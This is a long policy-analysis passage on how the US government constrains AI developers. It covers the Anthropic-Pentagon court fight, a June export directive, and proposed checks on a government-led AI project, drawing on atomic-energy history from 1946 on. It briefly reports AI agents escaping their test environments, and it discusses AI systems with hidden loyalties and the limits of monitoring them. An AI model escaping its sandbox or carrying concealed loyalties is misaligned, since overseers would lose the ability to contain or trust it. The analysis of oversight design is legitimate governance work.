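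Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She also pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described different threats.

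The dissent seems stronger on this point. Almost every software licence prohibits some uses, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry. It also lets the government avoid the difficulties with the DPA, because the Pentagon can exclude a company for keeping its terms even if it can't order the company to drop them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The majority's best reply is that a secretary responsible for soldiers' lives should not have to prove a supplier's motives before removing it from a weapons system.

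The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and they had not ruled on the request by mid-November. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

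### The June directive

The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hurt Anthropic's business more quickly than the designations had. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

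The directive restricted only foreigners, but the company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it could comply only by switching both models off. Americans and foreigners lost access for 18 days.

Anthropic might have had a good legal objection. The Commerce Department has told cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not necessarily an export of the software, and Fable 5's users don't receive its weights. The government could reply that the model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as a working cyberattack. The government would have a stronger case for restricting employees' access to the weights or code. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

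A challenge would also have been harder to bring than the one in California. The 2018 export law exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Anthropic could still have made constitutional arguments, but a court probably wouldn't have ruled in time. In the Pentagon case, Lin suspended the measures 17 days after filing, which is fast for a court. If Anthropic had sued on the first day of the June shutdown, a ruling at the same speed would have shortened the shutdown by one day.

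The dispute between Michael and Anthropic over the bypassed safeguards remains unresolved without a ruling. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to American organisations that officials had approved, so a temporary order had changed the old terms by giving the government a say over the company's customers.

### A voluntary process that can reject models

Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary vetting process ten days before the directive, disclaims any licensing requirement. This is legally prudent, because Congress has not required developers to get a licence, and a president who imposed that requirement alone would be relying on *Youngstown*'s second category at best.

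In practice, refusing to take part could be very risky for a company that had just seen Anthropic's models go offline. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Conner had already called the system de facto licensing in October. The unpublished framework behind the system left open which models it covers, who may read it, and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. Whether they may share them matters a lot to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot make American companies hand them over.

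A licensing law would normally state the criteria for refusing a license and let the company appeal. Under an informal system, a company may be unable to publish the rules and may have no formal refusal to challenge in court, so it can't easily show that officials have broken their own rules. Informality does have advantages, because officials can change the tests as models improve and a company can discuss a dangerous flaw without making it public. But officials could use the same freedom to delay a company they disliked.

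### Pressure on Nvidia and the NSA's request

The government can also influence companies without giving an order. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned over reports about his personal conduct and was back 11 days later. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pushed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and Trump said he had "convinced them".

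The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the board. An unnamed official said the law could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Trump's own account shows that he intervened, but whether anyone considered using the DPA is still disputed.

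The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the Defense Production Act does not let a president change a private company's personnel. If the report is right, officials considered threatening a lawful priority order for chips to get something the law doesn't let them demand. A court would find this hard to police, partly because a board that gives in has no reason to sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce businesses in order to suppress speech, but choosing a chief executive isn't obviously speech.

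The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is easier to justify. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks had been going on since the summer. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The statement did not announce a pause.

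No public evidence shows that the NSA cited any legal power, and it may not have needed one. The companies had raised the problem themselves, and the agency knows more about the field than any other part of the government. Cooperation probably gave everyone more time to replace weak encryption. But the agency also gained an advantage, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and outsiders can't tell how much each aim influenced the request. The NSA had a similar conflict in the 1970s, when academics began publishing strong encryption methods and it obtained a secrecy order on one inventor's patent application. The government withdrew that order after public protest. Academics knew about the order and could object to it, but for months few people outside the government and the companies knew of this year's request.

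### Limits on emergency powers

Congress finds it hard to end an emergency once a president has declared one. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, it has had to pass a law to do so, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would end most declared emergencies after 30 days unless a majority in each chamber voted to continue them.

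Congress could apply this limit to orders against AI developers and combine it with other rules. These measures would have had very different effects on this year's three disputes.

| Reform | February designations | June directive | NSA request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders expire after 30 days without Congress's approval | They would have ended in early April | No effect, because it lasted 18 days | No effect, because there was no known order |
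| A court hearing within a week | Relief might have come weeks earlier | A judge could have shortened the shutdown | No effect |
| Written reasons, published without the secret details | Anthropic could have corrected the claim that it could disable Claude | Outsiders could have judged how serious the bypass was | No effect unless the rule covered requests |
| Reports to Congress of informal demands | Little effect, because the threats soon became public | Committees could have learned what officials had asked for first | Committees would have known before the press |

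A 30-day limit alone is therefore too slow for AI. Courts can speed up urgent cases. *Youngstown* went through the lower courts and the Supreme Court within 55 days of Truman's order, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition. A statute could set a deadline for the courts and let a judge read classified evidence in private.

### Why officials want broad powers

Defenders of broad powers can say that nobody knows what the next emergency will look like, so a list of permitted orders would omit something important. Waiting may also be very damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 5 per cent chance that a newly found flaw would let attackers do $40 billion of damage within a week, which makes the expected damage $2 billion. If switching the model off for a week costs its users and owner $1 billion, the government should switch it off before the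 evidence is settled.

If a week of tests then shows that the chance was only 1 per cent, the expected damage falls to $400 million and the government should restore the model. The need to move quickly is a good reason to let officials act before a review, but a much weaker reason to let them continue without one.

The case for letting a government stop a model is stronger than the case for letting it change one. A mistaken shutdown costs money, but the government can reverse it within weeks. If an order made a developer train a model to obey the president in everything, the army might already depend on that model by the time a court ruled. Congress could sensibly let the executive keep a broad power to pause a release for a few days, but forbid it to order a developer to retrain a model or remove its safeguards without a specific statute. A president might still need a model changed urgently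 in a war, but Congress can pass a law quickly if most members agree.

### China and Britain

Britain's Parliament has given ministers the power to direct steel companies. It passed the law in a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, because the owner of British Steel was about to let its last blast furnaces go cold. Britain's general emergency law also lets ministers requisition property through regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

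Some British powers go further than American ones. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, secretly order a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. In early 2025 they reportedly gave Apple such an order for encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users. This seems much closer to ordering a product change than anything the US Defense Production Act clearly allows.

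In China, a 2017 law requires organisations to support national intelligence work, and a mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. Public AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The state holds small stakes with special rights in some units of large technology companies, and the Communist Party has committees inside many firms. A Chinese developer can negotiate with officials, but it can't expect a court to overrule the national leadership as Lin overruled Hegseth.

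### The ruling that would settle most

A decision by the full D.C. Circuit, or by the Supreme Court after it, would settle more than any other ruling in prospect. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Every challenge to a designation under the 2018 Act goes to this court, so its definition of a supply-chain risk would apply to every AI company that sells to the government. If the September ruling stands, a supplier can lose federal business for openly limiting how the government uses its model. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have to end the contract by ordinary means or try the DPA.

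A ruling on whether a president can use the DPA to order a company to retrain a model would matter even more for the concentration of power. But no president is known to have issued such an order, so no court has had the chance to decide.

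## Could a government-led AI project be kept in check?

A president who ran an AI project could order a model retrained without invoking the Defense Production Act, because the engineers would already work for the government. Whether anyone could refuse or reverse that order would depend on how Congress had set up the project.

### Four kinds of project

A government-led project is a frontier AI project that a state owns, directs or runs jointly with companies. The main forms differ in who holds the model's weights and who could resist an improper order.

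| Form | Who would hold the weights | Rough precedent | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | The government | The US national laboratories | Staff, and any outside contractor that manages the site |
| Merger of companies under state direction | One body formed from several companies | American railways from 1917 to 1920, which the government ran as a single system | Staff, and former owners if they keep any rights |
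| Public-private partnership | Usually the company, under contract | Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for Covid-19 vaccines | The company, for anything outside the contract |
| International consortium | A body that several states own | CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote | The other member states |

If development has to be centralised, Forethought prefers a partnership to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to whatever the project trains.

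### What exists in late 2026

The United States has no government-led project of this kind, though two recent initiatives sound like one. President Trump launched the first, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the energy secretary to run an American Science and Security Platform, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal data and AI tools. The order calls for models that specialise in particular fields of science, so Genesis does not build frontier models, which are general-purpose. But its computers could train large models, and the energy secretary reports on it each year to the president, who can dismiss the secretary.

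On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order does not create a government AI project, but the definition could later determine which systems a statute covers.

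Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal work on AI and consulting companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members also include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, and it must report within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027, on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's responsibility for it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets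 to work*).

None of these tasks involves training a model. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the force has no statutory authority, budget or place in government. But its leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, while also helping to coordinate the government's dealings with both companies. A body like this can put a lot of pressure on developers, and because Congress did not create it, no statute defines its purpose or who should inspect it.

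### One project or several

The case for merging frontier AI development into one project is that the companies would stop racing each other and could pool their safety spending, and the government would have only one set of weights to defend. Forethought accepts all of this. But a merger would not end the race with China, and might lead China to speed up. One theft could also expose everything the merged companies knew, whereas a theft from one company today exposes only that company's work.

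Forethought's main objection is that outsiders could no longer check the project. Only its own staff would know the latest methods for hiding or detecting secret loyalties in AI systems, and the systems that helped with an audit might have the same loyalty. Today a government can use one developer's systems to monitor another's, but if a single project were far ahead of everyone else, no other developer would have comparable systems to monitor it with. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would not be competing for customers. A security flaw in its systems would affect every agency that used them.

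Rivals also push one another to be more open. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins and Jared Kaplan's data on unreleased models both followed disclosures by OpenAI. A merged project would face much less pressure to disclose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several competing projects carry a 10 per cent risk of a disaster caused by haste or theft, and a 2 per cent risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Merging them into one project cuts the first risk to 5 per cent but raises the second to 8 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is about 12 per cent with several projects and 13 per cent with one. If good checks halve the single project's risk of a seizure of power, its total falls to 9 per cent and it becomes the better choice. The case for one project therefore depends heavily on whether the checks would work, and Congress would have to decide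 before it knew. A merger would also be hard to undo, because the former rivals would have shared their secrets and moved their staff.

An international project might be easier to trust. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions. Each country would regulate large training runs. An international agency would monitor and certify the national regimes. Only countries with certified regimes could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would develop frontier AI in a public-private partnership, which Belfield thinks could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by big technology companies or single states.

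The partnership would start with a pilot and later "fold in remaining projects". If it succeeded, no allied country would have a rival project left, so it would concentrate power even more than a national merger. The safeguard would have to be the partners' ability to restrain each other, and the United States would lead Belfield's version.

The proposal also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 would use up to 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's, and that only the richest companies and states could afford one. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's data suggest that algorithms have. Private companies have also found far more money than seemed likely in 2024. The first three institutions don't depend on the fourth, so governments could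 regulate and inspect several projects without merging them.

### How the checks would work

Congress could fix the project's purpose in a founding statute. If the statute allowed models for science and defence but banned any built to serve a person or party, a president who ordered a banned model would be in *Youngstown*'s third category, where presidential power is weakest. Federal agencies also may not spend money on anything Congress has not funded. The statute would need careful wording, because a president could describe almost any model as useful for defence.

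If a board led the project, no single director could carry out an order alone. Staggered terms would stop a new president from replacing the whole board at once, but how soon a president could appoint a majority would depend on the length of the terms. If seven members serve seven-year terms, with one ending each year, a president can fill a majority of the seats by the fourth year. With 14-year terms, like those of the Federal Reserve's governors, one seat opens every two years, and even a two-term president might wait until the eighth year for a majority. All this assumes that the president can't dismiss members early. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so fixed terms set by statute may not protect board members from dismissal.

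Congress could oversee the project through a committee with its own technical staff. Without such staff, members would have to rely on the project's engineers to explain what the project was doing. Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. From 1946, a joint committee of Congress had unusually strong powers over the new Atomic Energy Commission, which is a precedent for closely supervising a secret technology.

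An inspector general works inside an agency and can read its files and interview its staff. An inspector who finds a flagrant problem reports it to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. But presidents can dismiss inspectors. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

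Federal judges are much harder to remove. Ordinary lawsuits would come too late and might fail for lack of standing, so Congress could require a judge's approval before the project created any version of a model without its safeguards, much as police need a warrant for a wiretap. Courts might object that approving a model is too far from their normal work, so the statute would have to give them a definite legal question, such as whether it allowed the version's purpose.

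Forethought proposes giving legislators, auditors, allied officials and other trusted outsiders the same access to strategic capabilities as the head of state and the project's executives. If sharing a capability would be too dangerous, these people should at least be able to monitor its use. Allies might also have a veto. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. An ally is more likely to keep a veto if the project needs something from it. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies each, some of them in allied countries.

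If the rules for the AI's behaviour were published, everyone with access could test whether the model followed them. Forethought wants the rules to forbid use for an individual's or a party's political gain. Somebody has to interpret such rules, and could gain power by doing so. If the AI simply obeyed its developers' intentions, the developers could keep some of those intentions secret. If it deferred completely to an official committee, the committee could stage a coup. Forethought suggests that the AI might instead predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

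An end date in the statute would close the project unless Congress voted to renew it, so its supporters would regularly have to make their case. But surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has outlasted the law that authorised it, and Congress would have a strong reason to renew the project if the army had come to depend on its models. The statute should therefore also specify who gets the weights and the computers if the project ends, or require their destruction.

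### A model for the leader's own office

Suppose a project has all these checks, and the head of government orders it to build an unrestricted model for the leader's own office. The leader says refusals are slowing down urgent work. This could be true, which is one reason staff might follow the order.

| Who | How they would learn of it | What they could do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They receive the order | Refuse, and report it | Hours |
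| The board | Unrestricted versions need its vote | Refuse consent | Hours or days |
| A judge | The project must apply for approval | Withhold approval | A day or two |
| The congressional committee | It automatically gets a copy of each request | Question officials, then cut funding | Days for questions, months for funding |
| The inspector general | Logs, or a complaint from staff | Investigate and tell Congress | A week or more |
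| Allies with access | Notice, if the rules require it | Protest, or withhold what they supply | Weeks |

The speed of these checks matters because retraining a finished model to stop refusing can take hours or days. The inspector's report would probably reach Congress after the leader had the model. Only the engineers, the board and the judge could prevent the retraining. The others could still limit the damage if the model ran on the project's own servers, where somebody could switch it off. If the leader's office received a copy of the weights, nobody could reliably get it back. A rule that weights never leave the project would make the slower checks much more useful, particularly if several independent parties held the keys.

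Monitoring the computers might not reveal an order to remove a model's refusals. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. This would be a good way to find a secret run that used thousands of chips for months, but removing a model's refusals would take far less computing.

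If staff refused an improper order, a determined leader would look for someone willing to carry it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the third in line carried out the order. The resignations still helped, because the public protest that followed forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If AI agents did the project's engineering, a leader might not need to find a willing person at all. Forethought suggests configuring such systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. However, the agents would need to recognise the order as improper, and a request to build a model that refuses less often would look fairly ordinary.

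### The same order in December 2026

No central project exists, so a president who wanted such a model today would probably go to a company. Its executives and some of its engineers would learn of the order, but no one would have a clear duty to tell Congress or the public.

The government's current arrangements would do little to keep such a project in check. The voluntary vetting process from June gives officials access only before a release, for 30 days instead of the 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A private version for the president would never be released, so the process would not cover it, and the officials who run the process work for the president. The Super Intelligence Force also answers to the office that would give the order. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier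 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have asked for the kind of public information from the Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office that its predecessor supplied.

The strongest check is that a company can refuse. Anthropic did so in February and took 17 days to get a court to suspend the government's response. But the president could ask another supplier, and OpenAI and Google have already accepted broad terms for lawful uses. Much of the work of removing safeguards may also be unnecessary, since those in Claude Gov only recorded risks. The president could also have staff at a national laboratory download an open-weight model and remove its refusals without asking any company, though that model would be some months behind the best.

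The formal checks are much weaker today than in the project imagined above, but several companies could refuse, and at least one has shown that it will. A merger would end their independence. If Congress ever wants a merger, it should put the new checks in place first, because afterwards the project's leaders would have more power to resist them.

### Can oversight work in secret?

A frontier project would have to keep much of its work secret, which might leave its overseers unable to check it. Congress has faced this problem with intelligence agencies since the 1970s. It set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups.

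The committees have missed some very large programmes. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support Nicaraguan rebels, even though Congress had cut off military aid to them. Officials kept this from the committees until a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales. After the September 2001 attacks, only a few members of Congress learned that the NSA was conducting surveillance without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and was unable to consult his staff.

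Knowing about a programme is not always enough to keep it in check either. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew the answer was false but could not say so because the truth was classified. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden.

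The committees' best work shows that secret oversight can succeed, but slowly. Staff of the Senate committee read more than six million pages of CIA records about its interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the CIA searched their computers during the investigation. The committee concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House. It published a summary of its findings in December 2014, almost six years after the interrogation programme had ended.

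Congress could use the founding statute to fix some of the causes of these failures. The statute could require that the committee automatically receive a copy of every request for an unrestricted model, so that it no longer depended on officials to tell it. Members would need technical staff with security clearances from the start, the right to consult them, and a way to speak publicly. Senate rules already allow the full Senate to vote to release secrets over a president's objection, but it appears never to have done so, and the president's party may control the vote. The statute could let a minority of the committee publish only the fact that the leader had asked for an unrestricted model. This would reveal much less than most intelligence disclosures do.

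The leader should not be able to delay that notice. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019, shortly before a general election. The committee needed his clearance to publish it, and he gave it only after the vote. By then Parliament had to appoint a new committee, and the report did not come out until July 2020.

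## What civilian control of atomic energy after 1946 shows

Congress has once before put a secret and dangerous technology under a single government body. In 1946 it gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission and created a congressional committee to supervise the commission. The commission lasted about 28 years, long enough to show what happened to each check on it.

### The choice of 1945–46

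The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war, the War Department wanted officers to keep a role in the work, and its lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the bill would have let active officers sit on a part-time governing board and fill the two full-time posts beneath it.

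Many of the project's scientists objected to the officers' role and to the bill's long prison terms for breaking security rules. They formed associations and lobbied senators in Washington. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, at first supported the bill. It stalled in the Senate, where, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, some provisions looked like back doors to continued military influence.

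In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. Byron Miller, a lawyer who helped draft it, later said that some supporters thought they were choosing between war and peace, while many scientists simply wanted to escape military bureaucracy. He thought only "a few historically-minded souls" worried mainly about democracy, fearing that officers with authoritarian training might not respond to the public.

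News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the military's case. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a committee of officers with a broad right to review the commission's work, and after public protests the Senate limited its review to military applications. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and President Truman signed the final Act on 1 August 1946.

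### What the Act set up

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five commissioners in charge of atomic energy. The president chose them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After the first two years, one commissioner's five-year term would end each year, so a new president would normally need about three years to appoint a majority.

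The commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners had to give up their material in return for compensation. Researchers could borrow some, but never enough for a weapon. Congress also worried about commercial power, so the commission had to refuse any licence for peaceful use that might help create a monopoly, or attach conditions to prevent one.

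Four others had some hold over the commissioners:

- The president had to consent at least once a year to any production of bombs, and could order the commission to give them to the armed forces.
- The Military Liaison Committee, made up of officers, had to be consulted on military matters and could appeal to the president through the service secretaries.
- The General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the president appointed, gave scientific and technical advice.
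- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. It could summon witnesses and hire its own experts, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

The Joint Committee also handled all legislation on atomic energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee of modern times with that authority, and notes that people have described it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

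McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which would have released technical knowledge as freely as foreign and domestic policy allowed. By the time the bill reached Truman, a section called "Control of Information" had replaced it, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. All data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power became restricted unless the commission decided otherwise. A physicist's new idea could therefore be secret before any official had seen it, a doctrine later called "born secret". Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

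### Who held the bombs

The army handed over its bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission in the last weeks of 1946. The following April, the commissioners told Truman how many there were, aloud, because the number was so secret that they had left it blank in their written report. There were about 13, none of them assembled, and Truman was shocked.

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the bombs back to the military. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), describes the meeting. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers had to handle a weapon before they could rely on it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that only its staff had the expertise, and that civilian control was a matter of principle. The air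 force secretary then compared the bomb to manufactured goods, which improve when salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

The military had a practical grievance. Wainstein writes in the 1975 defence study *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* that tight civilian control had left many officers ignorant of atomic matters. In early 1948 only two teams could assemble bombs, and each would have needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb.

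Training solved this problem but also weakened civilian custody in practice. By about 1950, one permanent storage site had roughly 500 military personnel and 11 people from the commission. Soldiers guarded, inspected and repaired the bombs under the civilians' supervision. The commission could not have done this work without the soldiers and had no plan to do so.

Custody still restrained the military because early bombs came in two parts, and the commission could keep the nuclear core in the United States while the rest of the bomb went abroad. In the summer of 1950, as the Korean War began, Truman sent bombs without cores to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. In April 1951 he let the military have a few cores. Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, somehow heard about the request and called the White House, but Truman had already decided. President Eisenhower approved much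 larger transfers from 1953.

| End of June | Bombs in the stockpile | Who had custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The commission |
| 1948 | 56 | The commission |
| 1949 | 169 | The commission, with soldiers doing most of the work |
| 1951 | 438 | The commission, except for nine complete bombs sent to Guam |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Mostly the commission, but Eisenhower had just approved sending more cores to Guam and to ships |
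| 1956 | 3,620 | Divided, with the commission keeping all bombs above 600 kilotons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military, except for a central reserve |

In 1951 the military held about 2 per cent of the complete bombs. By January 1961 it held about 90 per cent, according to a historian quoted in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb). The totals come from the Department of Defense.

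The commission's custody of the largest bombs became partly nominal before it ended. From 1957, military officers acted as its custodians for these weapons at dispersed bases, even though civilian custody was meant to keep the bombs from the military. Engineers had also begun to seal the core inside the bomb, which made the bomb quicker to use but meant the core could no longer be stored separately.

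### Who could order their use

The Act regulated possession of the bombs but not who could order their use. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman had ordered that there be no further atomic attacks without his express authority. There was still no formal rule in May 1948, when the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked whether the military chiefs could authorise an attack themselves. That September, NSC-30, a National Security Council paper, stated that the decision belonged to the president.

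In 1950 the White House claimed that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". No statute contained this rule, which rested on presidential directives. *The President and the Bomb* traces it to Truman's fear that generals would use the bomb too readily. The rule was not designed to restrain a reckless president, who could order the bomb's use without anyone else's agreement.

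The 1943 Quebec Agreement, which Forethought cites as a model for AI, gave Britain a veto. American leaders kept the agreement from Congress, which passed the 1946 Act without knowing of it and cut Britain off from most atomic information. Officials had already reduced the veto to a promise of consultation by early 1946, and Britain gave up even that in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation. An ally's veto over an AI project would be safer in a published treaty or a statute, because legislators would then at least know if a new law violated it.

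Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. A 1956 agreement also let several commanders declare an emergency that would automatically transfer the commission's remaining bombs to the military. A new version in 1960 allowed only the Joint Chiefs or someone above them to trigger that transfer.

Advance permission gave more people the power to use the bomb, but it was the opposite of multi-party control because any one commander could act alone. Each extra commander therefore added to the risk of an unjustified attack.

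### What happened to the advisers and the secrets

Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1952. In October 1949 it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman ordered the work to continue. The committee could only advise, so Truman was entitled to overrule it. The Atomic Energy Commission did more damage to the independence of advice in 1954, when it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

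In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past links with communists. A security board heard the case in private in 1954, and his lawyers could not see some of the evidence. The commissioners then voted 4–1 against him, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision, partly because the commission had broken its own rules. Advisers who saw this could reasonably fear losing their access if they disagreed with the commission. AI developers could put similar pressure on outside evaluators if they controlled the evaluators' access.

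The commission used secrecy to avoid embarrassment as well as to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom did not know what they were being given. In April 1947 a commission official told staff not to release documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

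A House subcommittee described many radiation experiments in 1986, but they became a national scandal only after an Albuquerque newspaper identified some of the patients in 1993. In 1995 a presidential advisory committee reported that the government had sponsored several thousand human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. The Joint Committee had a legal right to full information for most of that time, but it either did not learn enough about the experiments or did not stop them.

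### Promoting an industry and regulating it

In 1954, a new Atomic Energy Act opened nuclear power to private companies. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) treats the act as the start of a private power industry. The Atomic Energy Commission still owned the fuel, but it could now license companies to build and run reactors. It had to both promote nuclear power and decide whether particular reactors were safe enough.

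These duties soon clashed. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report and approved construction. After one commissioner told Congress about the advisers' doubts, lawmakers required such reports to be made public. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

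By the 1970s many critics thought the commission was too close to the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons production to a separate agency. The Joint Committee had also enthusiastically promoted nuclear power, and it lasted only until 1977. Congress then divided the Joint Committee's work among ordinary committees, which kept the right to be fully informed.

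### How well did it work?

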